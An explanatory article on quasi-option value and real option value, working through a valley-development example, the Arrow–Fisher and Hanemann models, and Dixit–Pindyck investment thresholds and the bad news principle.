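# Real options and quasi-option value in irreversible decisions

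## Irreversible choices, uncertainty and learning

Quasi-option value and real option value are economic measures of the gain from delaying an irreversible action while better information is on its way. Environmental economists developed the first for decisions such as clearing a forest, and investment theorists developed the second for firms deciding when to invest in a factory or a mine. Both groups were correcting analysts' habit of approving any project whose expected benefits exceeded its expected costs, as if the only alternative to acting today were never to act.

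A small example illustrates most of the theory. The owner of a wild valley must decide whether to develop it now or wait one period. Development is irreversible. If she develops the valley now, it yields 2 in the first period and 6 in the second. If she waits, it yields 0 in the first period, and in the second she can either develop it, which yields 6, or keep it wild, which yields either 0 or 14. Today she considers those two values equally likely, but she will know which is correct before she makes the second choice.

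Versions of this problem appear throughout the literature. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, presents it as a decision tree for a piece of land. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, considers a forest that a government could convert to farmland. The example treats the farm income as certain and the forest's value as uncertain. This is fairly realistic, because people know roughly what cleared land will grow but much less about what an intact forest does for them or what useful genetic material it might contain.

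### Why all three ingredients have to be there

Developing the valley is irreversible, the value of the wild valley is uncertain, and the owner learns that value before she has to choose again. In *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003) list almost the same features of a firm's investments. Their third is freedom over timing, which they consider valuable because it lets the investor wait for new information.

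Suppose first that the owner could pull down the buildings and fully restore the valley at no cost. She would develop today, collect the 2, hear the news at the start of the second period, and restore the valley if the news was good. The information would still be useful to her, but she could use it fully whether or not she had waited. This is why Mäler can leave future information out of the analysis when a decision can be reversed at no cost.

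If she already knew how much the wild valley was worth, she could decide today what to do in both periods. If it were worth 14, she would be right to leave it alone, but she would not be waiting for information.

In the last case, she never learns. She faces the same fifty-fifty gamble in the second period as in the first, so she could have made any later decision at the start. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the option to postpone and the information gained by waiting each have value only because of the other.

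Fisher's statement needs qualifying because, as the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out, delay can also be worthwhile when the action will do more good later. For example, a firm might put off building a plant because its market is growing on a perfectly predictable schedule. That gain doesn't come from learning, so economists who want to measure the value of learning have to exclude it.

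There is some disagreement over which of the three matters most. The OECD chapter mentions a view that uncertainty and learning matter most and irreversibility matters little. The valley example suggests that uncertainty and learning make the information valuable, while irreversibility means that the decision-maker can use it only if they have waited.

The valley example is also simpler than many real decisions because the owner learns the news at a fixed date, whatever they do. Mäler deliberately excludes information that somebody has to search for. Sometimes the only way to learn is to try something, such as drilling a well, and then the owner may learn nothing by waiting.

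### Degrees of irreversibility

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that irreversibility remains poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. In economics, a choice can be called irreversible if some earlier possibilities cannot be restored, or can be restored only at a cost. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. For example, according to the OECD chapter, farmland can grow back into a secondary forest that may look just like the original primary forest but differs from it ecologically.

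Mäler models partly reversible choices by including a cost of restoration. In one version, each unit of restored land costs a fixed amount. If that cost is zero, the choice is fully reversible, and as the cost rises the model approaches full irreversibility. Suppose the valley's owner has developed it and then learns that a wild valley would be worth 14. Leaving the buildings up pays 6, and restoring the valley pays 14 less the cost of restoration, so she restores it only if that cost is below 8. At 8 or more she gains nothing by restoring it, so the development is effectively irreversible for her even if restoration is technically easy.

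Often nobody knows beforehand whether a change will be permanent. Mäler also considers this case, giving the change some probability of being irreversible. He assumes that each increase in development adds less benefit than the one before. The best amount to develop now then lies between the amount that would be right if the change were reversible and the smaller amount that would be right if it were permanent, and it falls as the probability of permanence rises. This holds even if no new information is expected, so it is a separate reason for caution from the one in the valley example. Uncertainty about permanence can also justify more development, since some changes prove easier to reverse than people expected.

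Either harm to nature or spending can make an option irreversible. Money spent on equipment with only one use cannot be recovered, and the OECD chapter gives fishing fleets as the stock example. The chapter finds both kinds of irreversibility in climate policy, where a government cannot recover what it spends on cutting emissions or undo the warming that builds up while it waits. Advice to keep options open gives little guidance when each course closes some of them.

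### Expected value, discounting and the NPV rule

The expected value of an uncertain payoff is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. The expected value of leaving the valley wild in the second period is ½ × 0 + ½ × 14 = 7. Even someone who cares only about expected value, and so has no dislike of risk, can gain from learning before she commits.

Discounting converts later payoffs into present values. At an interest rate r, a payoff of x one year from now is worth x/(1 + r) today, so at 5 per cent a payment of 105 next year is worth 100 now. The valley's payoffs are already in present values, so r does not appear in the calculations. A higher rate would shrink all the second-period figures but would not change the 2 that the owner earns by developing immediately.

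With these two pieces one can define a project's net present value, or NPV: the expected discounted gain from carrying it out now rather than never. The NPV rule is to go ahead whenever that figure is positive. Fisher gives a standard business case, adapted from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A firm can spend I on a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for P₀ today. From next year the price will be higher by a fraction u, with probability q, or lower by a fraction d, with probability 1 − q, and it will stay there. Since a fixed yearly payment that starts next year and never ends is worth the payment divided by r, the factory's expected present value is

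V₀ = P₀ + [q(1 + u)P₀ + (1 − q)(1 − d)P₀] / r

and its NPV is V₀ − I.

In the valley, developing now is worth 2 + 6 = 8 and never developing is worth 7 on average, so the NPV is 1 and an owner who follows the NPV rule develops. She would be right if her only choices were to develop now or never. But she can also wait one period and then decide, an option the comparison omits. Fisher concedes that using expected values in place of benefits that will later be observed may seem irrational, and adds that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done it. Investment theory corrects the rule by requiring a project's value to exceed its cost by some margin before a firm commits.

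### The value of information

The value of information is the rise in expected payoff from choosing after learning something rather than before. Suppose a player wins 10 for correctly guessing the result of a fair coin toss. Her expected payoff is 5 if she guesses without looking. If she can look first, she is sure to win 10, so looking is worth 5. If she gets only a blurred glimpse that lets her guess correctly four times in five, her expected payoff is 8, so the glimpse is worth 3.

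For perfect information the general formula is

value of information = E[maxₐ u(a, z)] − maxₐ E[u(a, z)]

where z is the unknown fact, a is the action, u is the payoff and E stands for the expected value. In the first term one picks the best action separately for each possible fact and then averages. In the second one has to pick a single action that does best on average. The difference is never negative, because a person who has learned something can always ignore it and act as she would have done before. It is zero when nothing she might learn would change what she does.

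That last condition ties information to irreversibility. Mäler defines the value of information conditional on the first-period choice. If the owner has left the valley wild, she will keep it that way after good news and develop it after bad news, so the news has value. If she has already developed it, the same news is worth nothing to her because she has only one option left.

### The valley as a Markov decision process

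The Markov decision process, a model of choice over time common in operations research and computer science, is a more general notation for these problems. It has states (the situations the chooser can be in) and actions (what she can do in each state). An action brings a reward and moves her to another state, possibly by chance. The process is called Markov because the reward and the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the action, not on how she got there. Anything the chooser has learned and can still use must therefore be part of the state.

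| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild, worth unknown | Develop | 2 | Developed |
| Wild, worth unknown | Leave | 0 | Wild, known worth 14 or wild, known worth 0, with chance ½ each |
| Wild, known worth 14 | Keep | 14 | No change |
| Wild, known worth 14 | Develop | 6 | Developed |
| Wild, known worth 0 | Keep | 0 | No change |
| Wild, known worth 0 | Develop | 6 | Developed |
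| Developed | Carry on | 6 | No change |

The owner begins in the top row and counts rewards for only two periods. In longer problems, modellers usually multiply each later reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1, once for each period of delay.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. One example is "Leave the valley for now, then keep it wild if the news is good and develop it if the news is bad." The owner has five policies to choose from. She can develop at once, or she can wait and follow one of four plans, because she can either keep or develop the valley after good news and do either after bad news. The NPV rule compares only two of these policies, developing at once and keeping the valley wild whatever the news.

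"Developed" is an absorbing state, meaning that no action leads out of it. A state is reachable from another if some sequence of actions can lead there, whether or not the outcome also depends on chance. The owner can reach all three other states from the starting state, but once she is in "developed" she can reach only that state. "Developed" needs only one row because news about a wild valley no longer affects anything she can do. If she could pay to restore the land, the model would need a "restore" action and two developed states, one for each piece of news, because the news would again be useful to her.

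Leaving the valley undeveloped also closes something off, because the owner can never return to the state in which the worth is unknown and the first period's 2 is still available. This is Sunstein's point about time in another form. Development differs in how little remains reachable afterwards. But the number of reachable states is a poor guide to value, because some of them may be worth nothing to anybody. POWER, a measure by Alexander Turner and co-authors, instead averages the best value attainable from a state over many possible reward functions.

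### Two separate beginnings

The environmental version appeared in two papers in 1974. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, started from the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated a matter of chance as certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, had in mind a ring road around Paris that would go through public forests. In environmental economics, "option value" already meant a different, static quantity that depends on people's aversion to risk and can be positive or negative, so Arrow and Fisher called theirs quasi-option value.

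The investment version came out of finance. In their 1982 working paper *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel asked when a firm should undertake an irreversible project whose benefits and cost both fluctuate. Dixit and Pindyck developed the subject in their 1994 book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*, and likened an opportunity to invest to a call option, which is the right, without the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. Mäler notes that, unlike the environmental papers, this later work used stochastic differential equations, which describe values that drift and fluctuate randomly in continuous time.

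Readers of the 1994 book asked how its option value related to the older quasi-option value. Fisher, who had co-written one of the 1974 papers, answered that the two models were formally equivalent, and hoped this would let environmental economists use the much larger body of results on investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, later showed that the two values measure different things.

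## Quasi-option value: the theory from environmental economics

The NPV rule favours developing the valley at once, by 8 to 7. Arrow and Fisher, and Henry in the same year, showed that such a comparison is biased against waiting if the owner will learn more before her next decision. Quasi-option value measures this bias, which is large enough in the valley's case to reverse the decision.

### The two-period model

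Later writers mostly use the notation of the economist Michael Hanemann. Fisher and Krutilla (1983) adopted it in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* because they found it clearer than the original. A decision-maker has a tract of land of size 1. She develops a share d₁ in the first period and a further share d₂ in the second. Neither share can be negative, because nobody can undo development, and together they cannot exceed 1.

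The first-period benefit, B₁(d₁), includes what the developed land earns and what the remaining wild land provides. The second-period benefit, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), depends on total development so far and on an unknown fact θ, such as whether a plant on the land will yield a medicine.

The model also assumes that benefits are linear, so each extra hectare of development adds the same amount. If the first hectare is worth developing, so is the last, which leaves only d₁ = 0 and d₁ = 1 to compare. Finally, the decision-maker learns θ at the start of the second period whatever she did in the first. Fisher and Krutilla defend this assumption by pointing out that people discover the useful properties of a wild species by studying it, not by clearing its habitat.

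For the valley, B₁(0) = 0 and B₁(1) = 2. In the second period, B₂(1, θ) = 6 regardless of θ, while B₂(0, θ) is either 0 or 14.

### Choosing before or after the news

Suppose the owner leaves the valley wild in the first period but will learn nothing. She has to choose her second-period action on the basis of averages, so her expected payoff is

V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

If she will learn θ, she can choose the better action in each case, and her expected payoff is

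V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The two formulas contain the same numbers and differ only in whether she averages before choosing or chooses before averaging. If she develops at once, she has nothing left to choose, and her payoff is the same with or without the news:

V∗(1) = V̂(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Quasi-option value is the gain from learning when the land is still wild:

quasi-option value = V̂(0) − V∗(0) = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

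In the valley, V∗(0) is the larger of 7 and 6, which is 7. With learning, the owner keeps the valley wild after good news and gets 14, or develops it after bad news and gets 6, so V̂(0) = ½ × 14 + ½ × 6 = 10. The quasi-option value is 10 − 7 = 3. Developing at once is still worth 8, which is less than 10, so she should wait.

The difference can never be negative. For every value of θ, the larger of the two payoffs is at least as great as either one, so its average is at least as great as the larger of the two payoffs' separate averages. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies because the maximum is a convex function.

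One can also get 3 by calculating how much the news saves her. If the owner left the valley wild but had to commit to a plan today, she would plan to keep it wild. Half the time that plan would be wrong and cost her 6, so the news saves her ½ × 6 = 3 on average.

The quasi-option value depends on how far apart the possible values are. If the wild valley were worth either 4 or 10, its average would still be 7, but the quasi-option value would be only 1, so waiting and developing would both be worth 8. If it were worth either 6 or 8, bad news would give her no reason to change her plan, so the quasi-option value would be zero.

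Developing at once can still be the right choice. An owner who ignores learning develops if the first-period gain exceeds 1, because on average the wild valley will later be worth 1 more than the developed one. An owner who allows for learning requires a gain of more than 4, which is 10 − 6. The actual gain of 2 falls between these thresholds. If it were 5, she should develop at once, even though she would give up a quasi-option value of 3. Arrow and Fisher accepted this from the start. In their account, irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against its costs in the usual way.

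The economist Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value need not be positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* that he had instead calculated the net benefit of preservation, V̂(0) − V̂(1). With a first-period gain of 5, this net benefit would be 10 − 11 = −1.

### The older "option value"

Unlike the "option value" that environmental economists had been debating since the 1960s, quasi-option value does not depend on the owner disliking risk. The derivation also works if she does, with payoffs measured in utility.

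Burton Weisbrod proposed in 1964 that preserving a place is worth more than what its visitors can expect to gain from it, because people who may want to visit one day will pay to keep that option. Several economists then worked out that this extra value is a risk premium. It is the most a person would pay now for the right to visit later at a set price, minus her expected consumer's surplus, the average amount by which a visit would be worth more to her than its price.

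Suppose a visit to a park is worth 100 more to a hiker than the entrance fee, and the park will close with probability ½ unless somebody pays to protect it. Guaranteed access raises her expected surplus by 50. If she dislikes risk, she might pay 60 for the guarantee, and the extra 10 would be her option value. If she were indifferent to risk, she would pay 50, and her option value would be zero.

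The hiker's option value is positive because protecting the park removes a risk. But preservation can also create risks. Fisher and Krutilla mention floods and power failures, which a town might suffer if it gave up a dam to keep a river wild. A risk-averse resident could then value preservation at less than the expected surplus from it, and the option value would be negative. Fisher calls this concept of option value essentially static because the hiker's problem involves no learning and no later decision that learning could improve.

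Environmental economists did not always use the prefix "quasi". Henry's other 1974 paper, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, omits it. As the older concept of option value lost favour, other environmental economists often dropped the prefix too, so "option value" in their later papers usually means quasi-option value.

### A value of information, on one condition

Both V̂(0) and V∗(0) start with an undeveloped valley, and they differ only in whether the owner will learn anything. Hanemann therefore interpreted quasi-option value as the value of information conditional on not developing in the first period. Traeger (2013) kept this interpretation in *What's the Option?*.

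The unconditional value of information is calculated by assuming that the owner makes her best first-period choice both with and without the information. If she expected to learn nothing, she would develop and get 8. If somebody offered, before she chose, to tell her at the start of the second period what the wild valley is worth, she would wait and get 10, so she should pay at most 2 for the information. If the offer came after she had already left the valley wild, the first period's 2 would be gone. She would then get 7 without the information and 10 with it, so she should pay up to 3.

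The two figures are sometimes equal and sometimes further apart, depending on how much she gains in the first period by developing:

| First-period gain from developing | Best choice without learning | Best choice with learning | Quasi-option value | Unconditional value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | Wait | Wait | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Develop | Wait | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | Develop | Develop | 3 | 0 |

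The remaining combination, in which the decision-maker would wait if learning were impossible but develop if it were possible, cannot occur in this model, because learning raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of developing unchanged.

The abstract of *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) describes option value as "distinct from but bounded by" the value of information in the overall decision. The value of information is the lower bound, though the wording could easily suggest that option value is the smaller of the two. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) goes through the same three cases and concludes that the conditional figure always equals or exceeds the unconditional one. When waiting is best with learning, both calculations start from V̂(0), but the conditional one subtracts V∗(0), while the unconditional one subtracts the best payoff available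 without learning, which may be larger. When developing is best with learning, the information is worth nothing to her.

### A correction, and not an extra benefit

An analyst who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will compare V∗(0) with V∗(1), or 7 with 8. Fisher and Krutilla ask what subsidy to preservation, S, would lead this analyst to the comparison he ought to have made. It has to satisfy

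[V∗(0) + S] − V∗(1) = V̂(0) − V̂(1)

Since V∗(1) and V̂(1) are equal, S is V̂(0) − V∗(0), the quasi-option value. A subsidy of 3 raises the analyst's value of waiting from 7 to 10. In their 1985 reply to Freeman, Fisher and Hanemann describe the same quantity as a shadow tax on development, which exists only in the analyst's accounts. A tax of 3 lowers the value of developing from 8 to 5, so waiting, at 7, is again better by 2.

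An analyst who has already allowed for learning should not add the 3, because her figure of 10 for waiting includes it. Adding it again would give 13. This would not change the decision in the valley, since waiting is the right choice anyway. But if the first-period gain were 5, developing would be worth 11, and the double counting would lead her to wait when she should develop.

Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a product of a properly structured decision analysis, not an input to it. They contrast it with existence value, the value people place on a wild area's existence even if they never use it. Existence value is a separate benefit, so an analyst who has counted only the gains to users still has to add it.

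Calculating quasi-option value requires V̂(0), which can already be compared directly with the value of developing, so quasi-option value does not simplify the decision. It is more useful for judging the size of the error in the conventional method. Fisher and Hanemann tried this in 1989 for a wild relative of corn that botanists had found in the mountains of the Mexican state of Jalisco. The plant is a perennial, so breeders might use it to develop a corn that farmers would not have to replant every year.

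They assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and a 90 per cent chance that development would pay off, up to $7 billion. On average, future development was worth $3.111 billion and preservation $0.763 billion. The option value was still $0.328 billion, because preservation might prove the better use. Development was therefore worth starting at once only if it would bring at least $0.328 billion more than preservation in the first period, whereas an analyst using only the averages would have approved it for any immediate advantage.

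The example shows that the correction can matter even when development looks about four times as valuable, but it is weak evidence about the real habitat, because Fisher and Hanemann chose the probabilities and the maximum development benefit themselves and call the example partly hypothetical. They also admit to "cheating", since botanists had already found the plant, and suggest treating the result as the option value in 1976, the year before the discovery.

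They also considered measuring option value by survey. The researcher would ask a planner what she would pay for information about future benefits, assuming she had not developed the land. This would avoid estimating every term in the formula, but the planner would have to weigh the same possibilities in her head. Few people have tried to measure the quantity, as Graham-Tomasi (1993) observed in *Quasi-Option Value* almost twenty years after the original papers.

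### Partial reversal and partial development

The basic model has only two choices in the first period, and information is useless after one of them. The simple formula needs changing when the choices are more realistic.

If the owner can restore the valley at a cost, information is still useful after she develops it. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) derives a more general correction for this case, equal to the value of information after waiting minus its value after developing. Suppose restoration costs 4. If she develops and then hears good news, she restores the valley and nets 10. If the news is bad, she leaves the buildings up and gets 6. Developing at once is therefore worth 2 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 10 with learning and 8 without it, so information is worth 2 after development. It is still worth 3 after waiting. The correction is 3 −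 2 = 1, which exactly cancels the 8-to-7 advantage of developing when she ignores learning. She should develop at once if restoration costs less than 4 and wait if it costs more.

Fisher and Hanemann considered pollution control, where failing to act may be the irreversible step. A lake that takes in nutrients for too long may never recover its trout, even after the inflow stops, whereas a government that builds a treatment plant and later regrets it can let the pollution resume. The correction then favours acting early. It would be negative if information were worth more after the step that was thought to close off options.

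Dividing the land raises a different difficulty. Suppose the owner can develop any share d of the valley in the first period and begins with the best building land, so that her first-period gain is 5d − 3d². Developing the whole valley still brings 2. In the second period each part of the land is worth the same as before, in proportion to its size. Her expected payoffs are then

without learning: 7 + 4d − 3d²

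with learning: 10 + d − 3d²

The owner's expected value is greatest when she develops two thirds of the valley if she ignores learning, and one sixth if she takes it into account. Learning still makes her more cautious, but different measures of quasi-option value now give different numbers. A tax of 3 per unit of development would lead an owner who ignored learning to develop one sixth. At that level, information is worth only 2.5, because one sixth of the valley is no longer available for a later choice. The unconditional value of information, which compares her best choice with learning to her best choice without it, is 1.75.

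With all-or-nothing development, the tax and the conditional value of information were both 3, so the early papers did not have to choose between them. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, proposed calling the tax a "quasi-option tax" and keeping "quasi-option value" for the change in net benefits. Hanemann had concluded from the difference between the two quantities that the concept was not well defined. Graham-Tomasi answered that both can be useful even if they are equal only in a special case. His distinction seems right, since the owner can use the tax to decide how far to develop and the value of information to decide how much to pay for research.

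Hanemann also found that when land can be partly developed, the prospect of learning does not always reduce the amount developed; the result depends on the shape of the payoffs. Fisher and Krutilla avoid this problem by dividing the land into parcels, each with its own linear benefits, and applying the all-or-nothing test to each, so that the owner develops no more parcels with learning than without it. This works only if the value of one parcel does not depend on what happens to the others, which they concede is the less plausible part of the argument. That assumption would fail, for example, for a forest whose animals need a large unbroken range.

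## Real options: the theory of when to invest

Investment theorists treat the opportunity to carry out a project as an asset that a firm gives up when it invests. They can value that asset with the mathematics of financial options and calculate how far the project's value must exceed its cost before the firm should invest.

### The widget factory

In their 1994 book, Dixit and Pindyck give figures for the widget factory. It costs 1,600 to build, none of which the firm can recover, and has no running costs. It makes one widget a year, which sells for 200 today. From next year on, the price will be either 300 or 100, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

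In *TIØ 1*, a set of lecture slides that follows the book, Siddiqui compares building a factory now with waiting a year. If the firm builds now, it earns 200 at once and an expected 200 a year from next year. Those later earnings are worth 200/0.1 = 2,000 today, so the factory is worth 2,200 and its NPV, after the 1,600 building cost, is 600. If the firm waits, it builds next year only if the price has risen. It then pays 1,600, or 1,455 in today's money, for sales worth 3,000 today. The price has a one-half chance of rising, so waiting is worth ½ × (3,000 − 1,455) = 773. The option to wait adds 773 − 600 = 173. This is the real option value, which differs from the factory's quasi-option value.

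The 173 is the average of a small loss and a large gain. If the price rises, the firm misses 200 in sales but saves 145 by paying a year later, so waiting costs it 55. If the price falls, waiting saves it 400, because it avoids paying 1,600 for a factory worth only 200 + 1,000 = 1,200. The average gain is ½ × 400 − ½ × 55 ≈ 173.

If the factory cost less than about 1,283, the firm should build at once. At that cost it would be indifferent, because waiting would lose it 83 if the price rose and save it 83 if the price fell. Siddiqui also calculates the value of being able to wait in terms of construction costs. A firm that can build only today for 1,600 is no better off than one that can build today or next year for 1,980.

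This result doesn't depend on the firm disliking risk. The firm could sell 11 widgets in advance, at 200 each, for delivery next year. It would then lose 1,100 on the contract if the price rose and gain 1,100 if it fell, which exactly offsets the change in the factory's value. Building now would be safe with this contract, but its NPV would still be 600, and waiting would still be worth 773.

Uncertainty about the cost of the investment can also make waiting worthwhile. Suppose widgets will always sell for 200, but next year the factory will cost either 800 or 2,400. Building now is worth 600 as before, and waiting to see whether the cost falls is worth 636.

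### An opportunity to invest as a call option

The right to build the factory is like a call option in which the factory is the share and the 1,600 cost of building it is the set price. Next year the factory will be worth either 3,300 or 1,100, including that year's widget, so the right to build it will be worth either 1,700 or nothing.

The firm uses up this right if it builds today, and Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, counts the lost right as part of the cost of investing. The full cost of the widget factory is then 1,600 + 773 = 2,373, which exceeds its value of 2,200, so the firm should wait. Pindyck says that firms acquire such rights through patents, land, technical knowledge, reputation or market position. He believes that options to invest and grow make up a substantial part of most firms' market value.

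The financial economist Stewart Myers introduced the term "real options" for such opportunities in 1977. They are "real" because the underlying asset is a factory, a mine or a business rather than a financial security. Trigeorgis, in *Real Options*, illustrates several kinds with an oil company that has a one-year lease on undeveloped land. The company can wait to see what happens to the oil price before drilling. Once it starts building it can stop halfway, and later it can enlarge the plant, run it below capacity or sell it. The option to sell resembles a put option, which is the right to sell a share at a set price. Trigeorgis would add the value of this flexibility to the ordinary NPV, but he notes that the options interact, so their combined value may differ from the sum of their separate values.

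The analogy also provides a second way to calculate the 773. Suppose an investor owns the right to build the factory and sells 8.5 widgets short, which means that she borrows them, sells them today and must buy them back next year. If the price rises, her right is worth 1,700 and the widgets cost her 2,550. If it falls, the right is worth nothing and the widgets cost her 850. She ends up 850 down either way, so the combination carries no risk and must earn the 10 per cent interest rate. She also has to pay the lender of the widgets 170, because their expected price does not rise and nobody would otherwise hold them. Writing F for what the right is worth today, her return is

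−850 − (F − 1,700) − 170 = 0.1 × (F − 1,700)

and F = 773.

This method needs no assumption about how much investors dislike risk, but it does need a traded asset whose price moves with the value of the project. Oil and copper projects usually meet that condition, but a project for a product unlike anything on the market may not. Without such an asset, one can still compare the expected payoffs of waiting and investing, as in the first calculation, but must then choose a discount rate. Pindyck concedes that theory cannot determine the correct rate without restrictive assumptions about investors' or managers' preferences.

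### The investment threshold

Most prices do not change once and then stay put. In the simplest case in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, which appeared as a journal article in 1986, McDonald and Siegel fix the cost I and let the project's value V follow geometric Brownian motion:

dV = αV dt + σV dz

The first term is steady growth at a yearly rate α. The second adds random shocks, where dz has an average of zero and the volatility σ sets the size of the shocks. A volatility of 20 per cent means that yearly percentage changes in V have a standard deviation of about 20 per cent. The valley's owner will know everything by the second period, whereas this firm learns only by watching V move. It always knows the project's current value, but future values stay uncertain however long it waits.

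Pindyck writes the cost of waiting as δ, the return investors require from owning the project minus the rate at which its value is expected to grow. For a block of flats, δV is the yearly rent that someone with only the right to build does not collect. If δ were zero, the firm would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest. If δ were extremely large, waiting would never be worthwhile, and the NPV rule would be correct.

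Because the right to invest never expires, the best policy is to choose a barrier V∗ and invest the first time V reaches it. McDonald and Siegel worked out how much a payment of 1 at that moment is worth today. When V is still below the barrier, the answer is (V/V∗)^β, where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

and r is the interest rate. β is always greater than 1, and greater volatility brings it closer to 1. On reaching the barrier the firm gains V∗ − I, so the right to invest is worth

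F(V) = (V∗ − I)(V/V∗)^β

A high barrier brings the firm a larger gain, but later, and perhaps never. The barrier that makes F(V) as large as possible is

V∗ = I × β/(β − 1)

The investment threshold is the project value at which investing at once becomes better than waiting. If β = 2 and the project costs 1 and is currently worth 1, the right to invest is worth 0.22 when the investor waits for the project's value to reach 1.5, 0.25 when the investor waits for 2, and 0.22 when the investor waits for 3.

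Textbooks usually derive the same result from two conditions at the threshold. Value matching requires the right to invest to be worth V∗ − I there, because the firm gives up that right and pays I to get a project worth V∗. Smooth pasting requires the curve F(V) to have the same slope as the line V − I where they meet, so that there is no kink. If there were a kink, the firm could do better by investing at a slightly different value of V.

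The economist Yishay Maoz explains smooth pasting in economic terms in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*. Waiting for a higher V lowers the present value of what the firm will receive, but also of what it will pay. The firm should raise the barrier until the two reductions are equal.

When r and δ are both 4 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Volatility of V per year | β | Threshold as a multiple of cost (V∗/I) | Value of the right to invest when V = I = 1 |
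|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 | 0.45 |

At a volatility of 20 per cent, about what McDonald and Siegel gave for the stock market as a whole, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Pindyck considers 20 or 30 per cent conservative for many projects. The last column shows that the right to carry out a project with an NPV of zero can be worth a quarter of the project's cost or more.

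The results are similar when the price of the product follows the random process and the firm can halt production without cost. Pindyck considers a project that costs 100, plus 10 a year to run. If the price never changed, the firm should invest at any price above 14. If the price has a volatility of 20 per cent, the firm should wait until it reaches 23.8, and at 40 per cent volatility it should wait until the price reaches 34.9.

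Volatility therefore makes the right to invest more valuable and the firm slower to use it. Pindyck sees this in what oil companies did in the mid-1980s. Oil had become cheaper but its future price seemed less certain, and the companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them.

The effect of interest rates is less clear. Pindyck finds that a higher rate raises the threshold if δ stays the same, because delaying the payment saves the firm more. In the 20 per cent row, doubling r to 8 per cent would raise the threshold from 2.00 to 2.78 times the cost. McDonald and Siegel find the opposite, because they keep the growth rate of V constant. A higher interest rate then also raises the cost of waiting. In one of their examples, the threshold falls from 2.00 to 1.56 when the rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent.

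The formula is exact only for geometric Brownian motion. If prices tend to return to a normal level, as those of copper and coffee may, the threshold usually has to be computed numerically. The formula has still become the standard benchmark, and Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2007) tested it on students in *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*.

### The bad news principle

A wider range of possible prices makes waiting more valuable, but the high and low ends of the range do not contribute equally. If the high widget price were 400 instead of 300, building now would be worth 1,100 and waiting would be worth 1,273, so the difference would still be 173. The firm will own a factory in the high-price case whether or not it waits, so raising that price adds the same amount to the value of both plans.

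Siddiqui's slides derive this for any starting price P₀. With probability q the price rises, and otherwise it falls by a fraction d. Building at once is better when P₀ exceeds

I × [r/(1 + r)] × [r + (1 − q)] / [r + (1 − q)(1 − d)]

The formula does not include the size of the possible price rise. If the price could fall by half, the firm should build at once if widgets sell for more than 249. If it could fall by three quarters, the firm should wait until the price is above 388. If the price could never change, the firm could build at any price above 145.

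This is the bad news principle, which economists attribute to Ben Bernanke. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a 1980 working paper published as an article in 1983, Bernanke argues that a firm should invest if the cost of delay exceeds the expected size of a mistake multiplied by the probability that new information will reveal one. For a given cost of delay, only the outcomes that would make the firm regret investing count. A change in the odds can therefore raise a project's expected return and still give the firm more reason to wait, if it also makes the bad outcomes worse.

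Maoz finds a similar result in continuous time, where changes that affect only sufficiently high profits can leave the threshold unchanged. Good news can still matter indirectly, by changing the probabilities. If the price is more likely to rise, it is less likely to fall, so the firm has less reason to wait.

Bernanke wanted to explain why investment collapses in some years and surges in others. His example is an energy-importing country whose suppliers have just formed a cartel. Firms can invest in machines that use a lot of energy or in machines that save it, but they cannot convert one kind into the other. Investment may collapse even though either machine looks better than holding on to the money, because a firm that waits will learn whether the cartel is going to last. Once firms know, they invest at the same time.

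As in the valley, uncertainty is a reason to wait only if waiting is likely to reduce it. An election next month is a better reason to postpone a dam than unpredictable weather, which will be no more predictable later. Pindyck also concludes from this theory that stable and credible government policies may encourage more investment than tax incentives do.

### Entry, exit and hysteresis

Leaving an industry can be as hard to reverse as entering it. A mining company that closes a mine may have to restore the land, and it would have to spend again to reopen. Keeping the mine open preserves the chance to profit from a higher price, so the company has a reason to accept losses for a while.

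Pindyck summarises a 1989 model of Dixit's in which a firm pays k to enter an industry, l to leave it and w a year to operate. If the discount rate is ρ and the price never changes, the firm should enter when the price is above w + ρk and leave when it is below w − ρl. For example, if operating costs 10 a year, entering costs 100, leaving costs 50 and the discount rate is 4 per cent, the firm should enter above 14 and leave below 8. Uncertainty raises the entry threshold and lowers the exit threshold, and Dixit found that even modest volatility could move them considerably.

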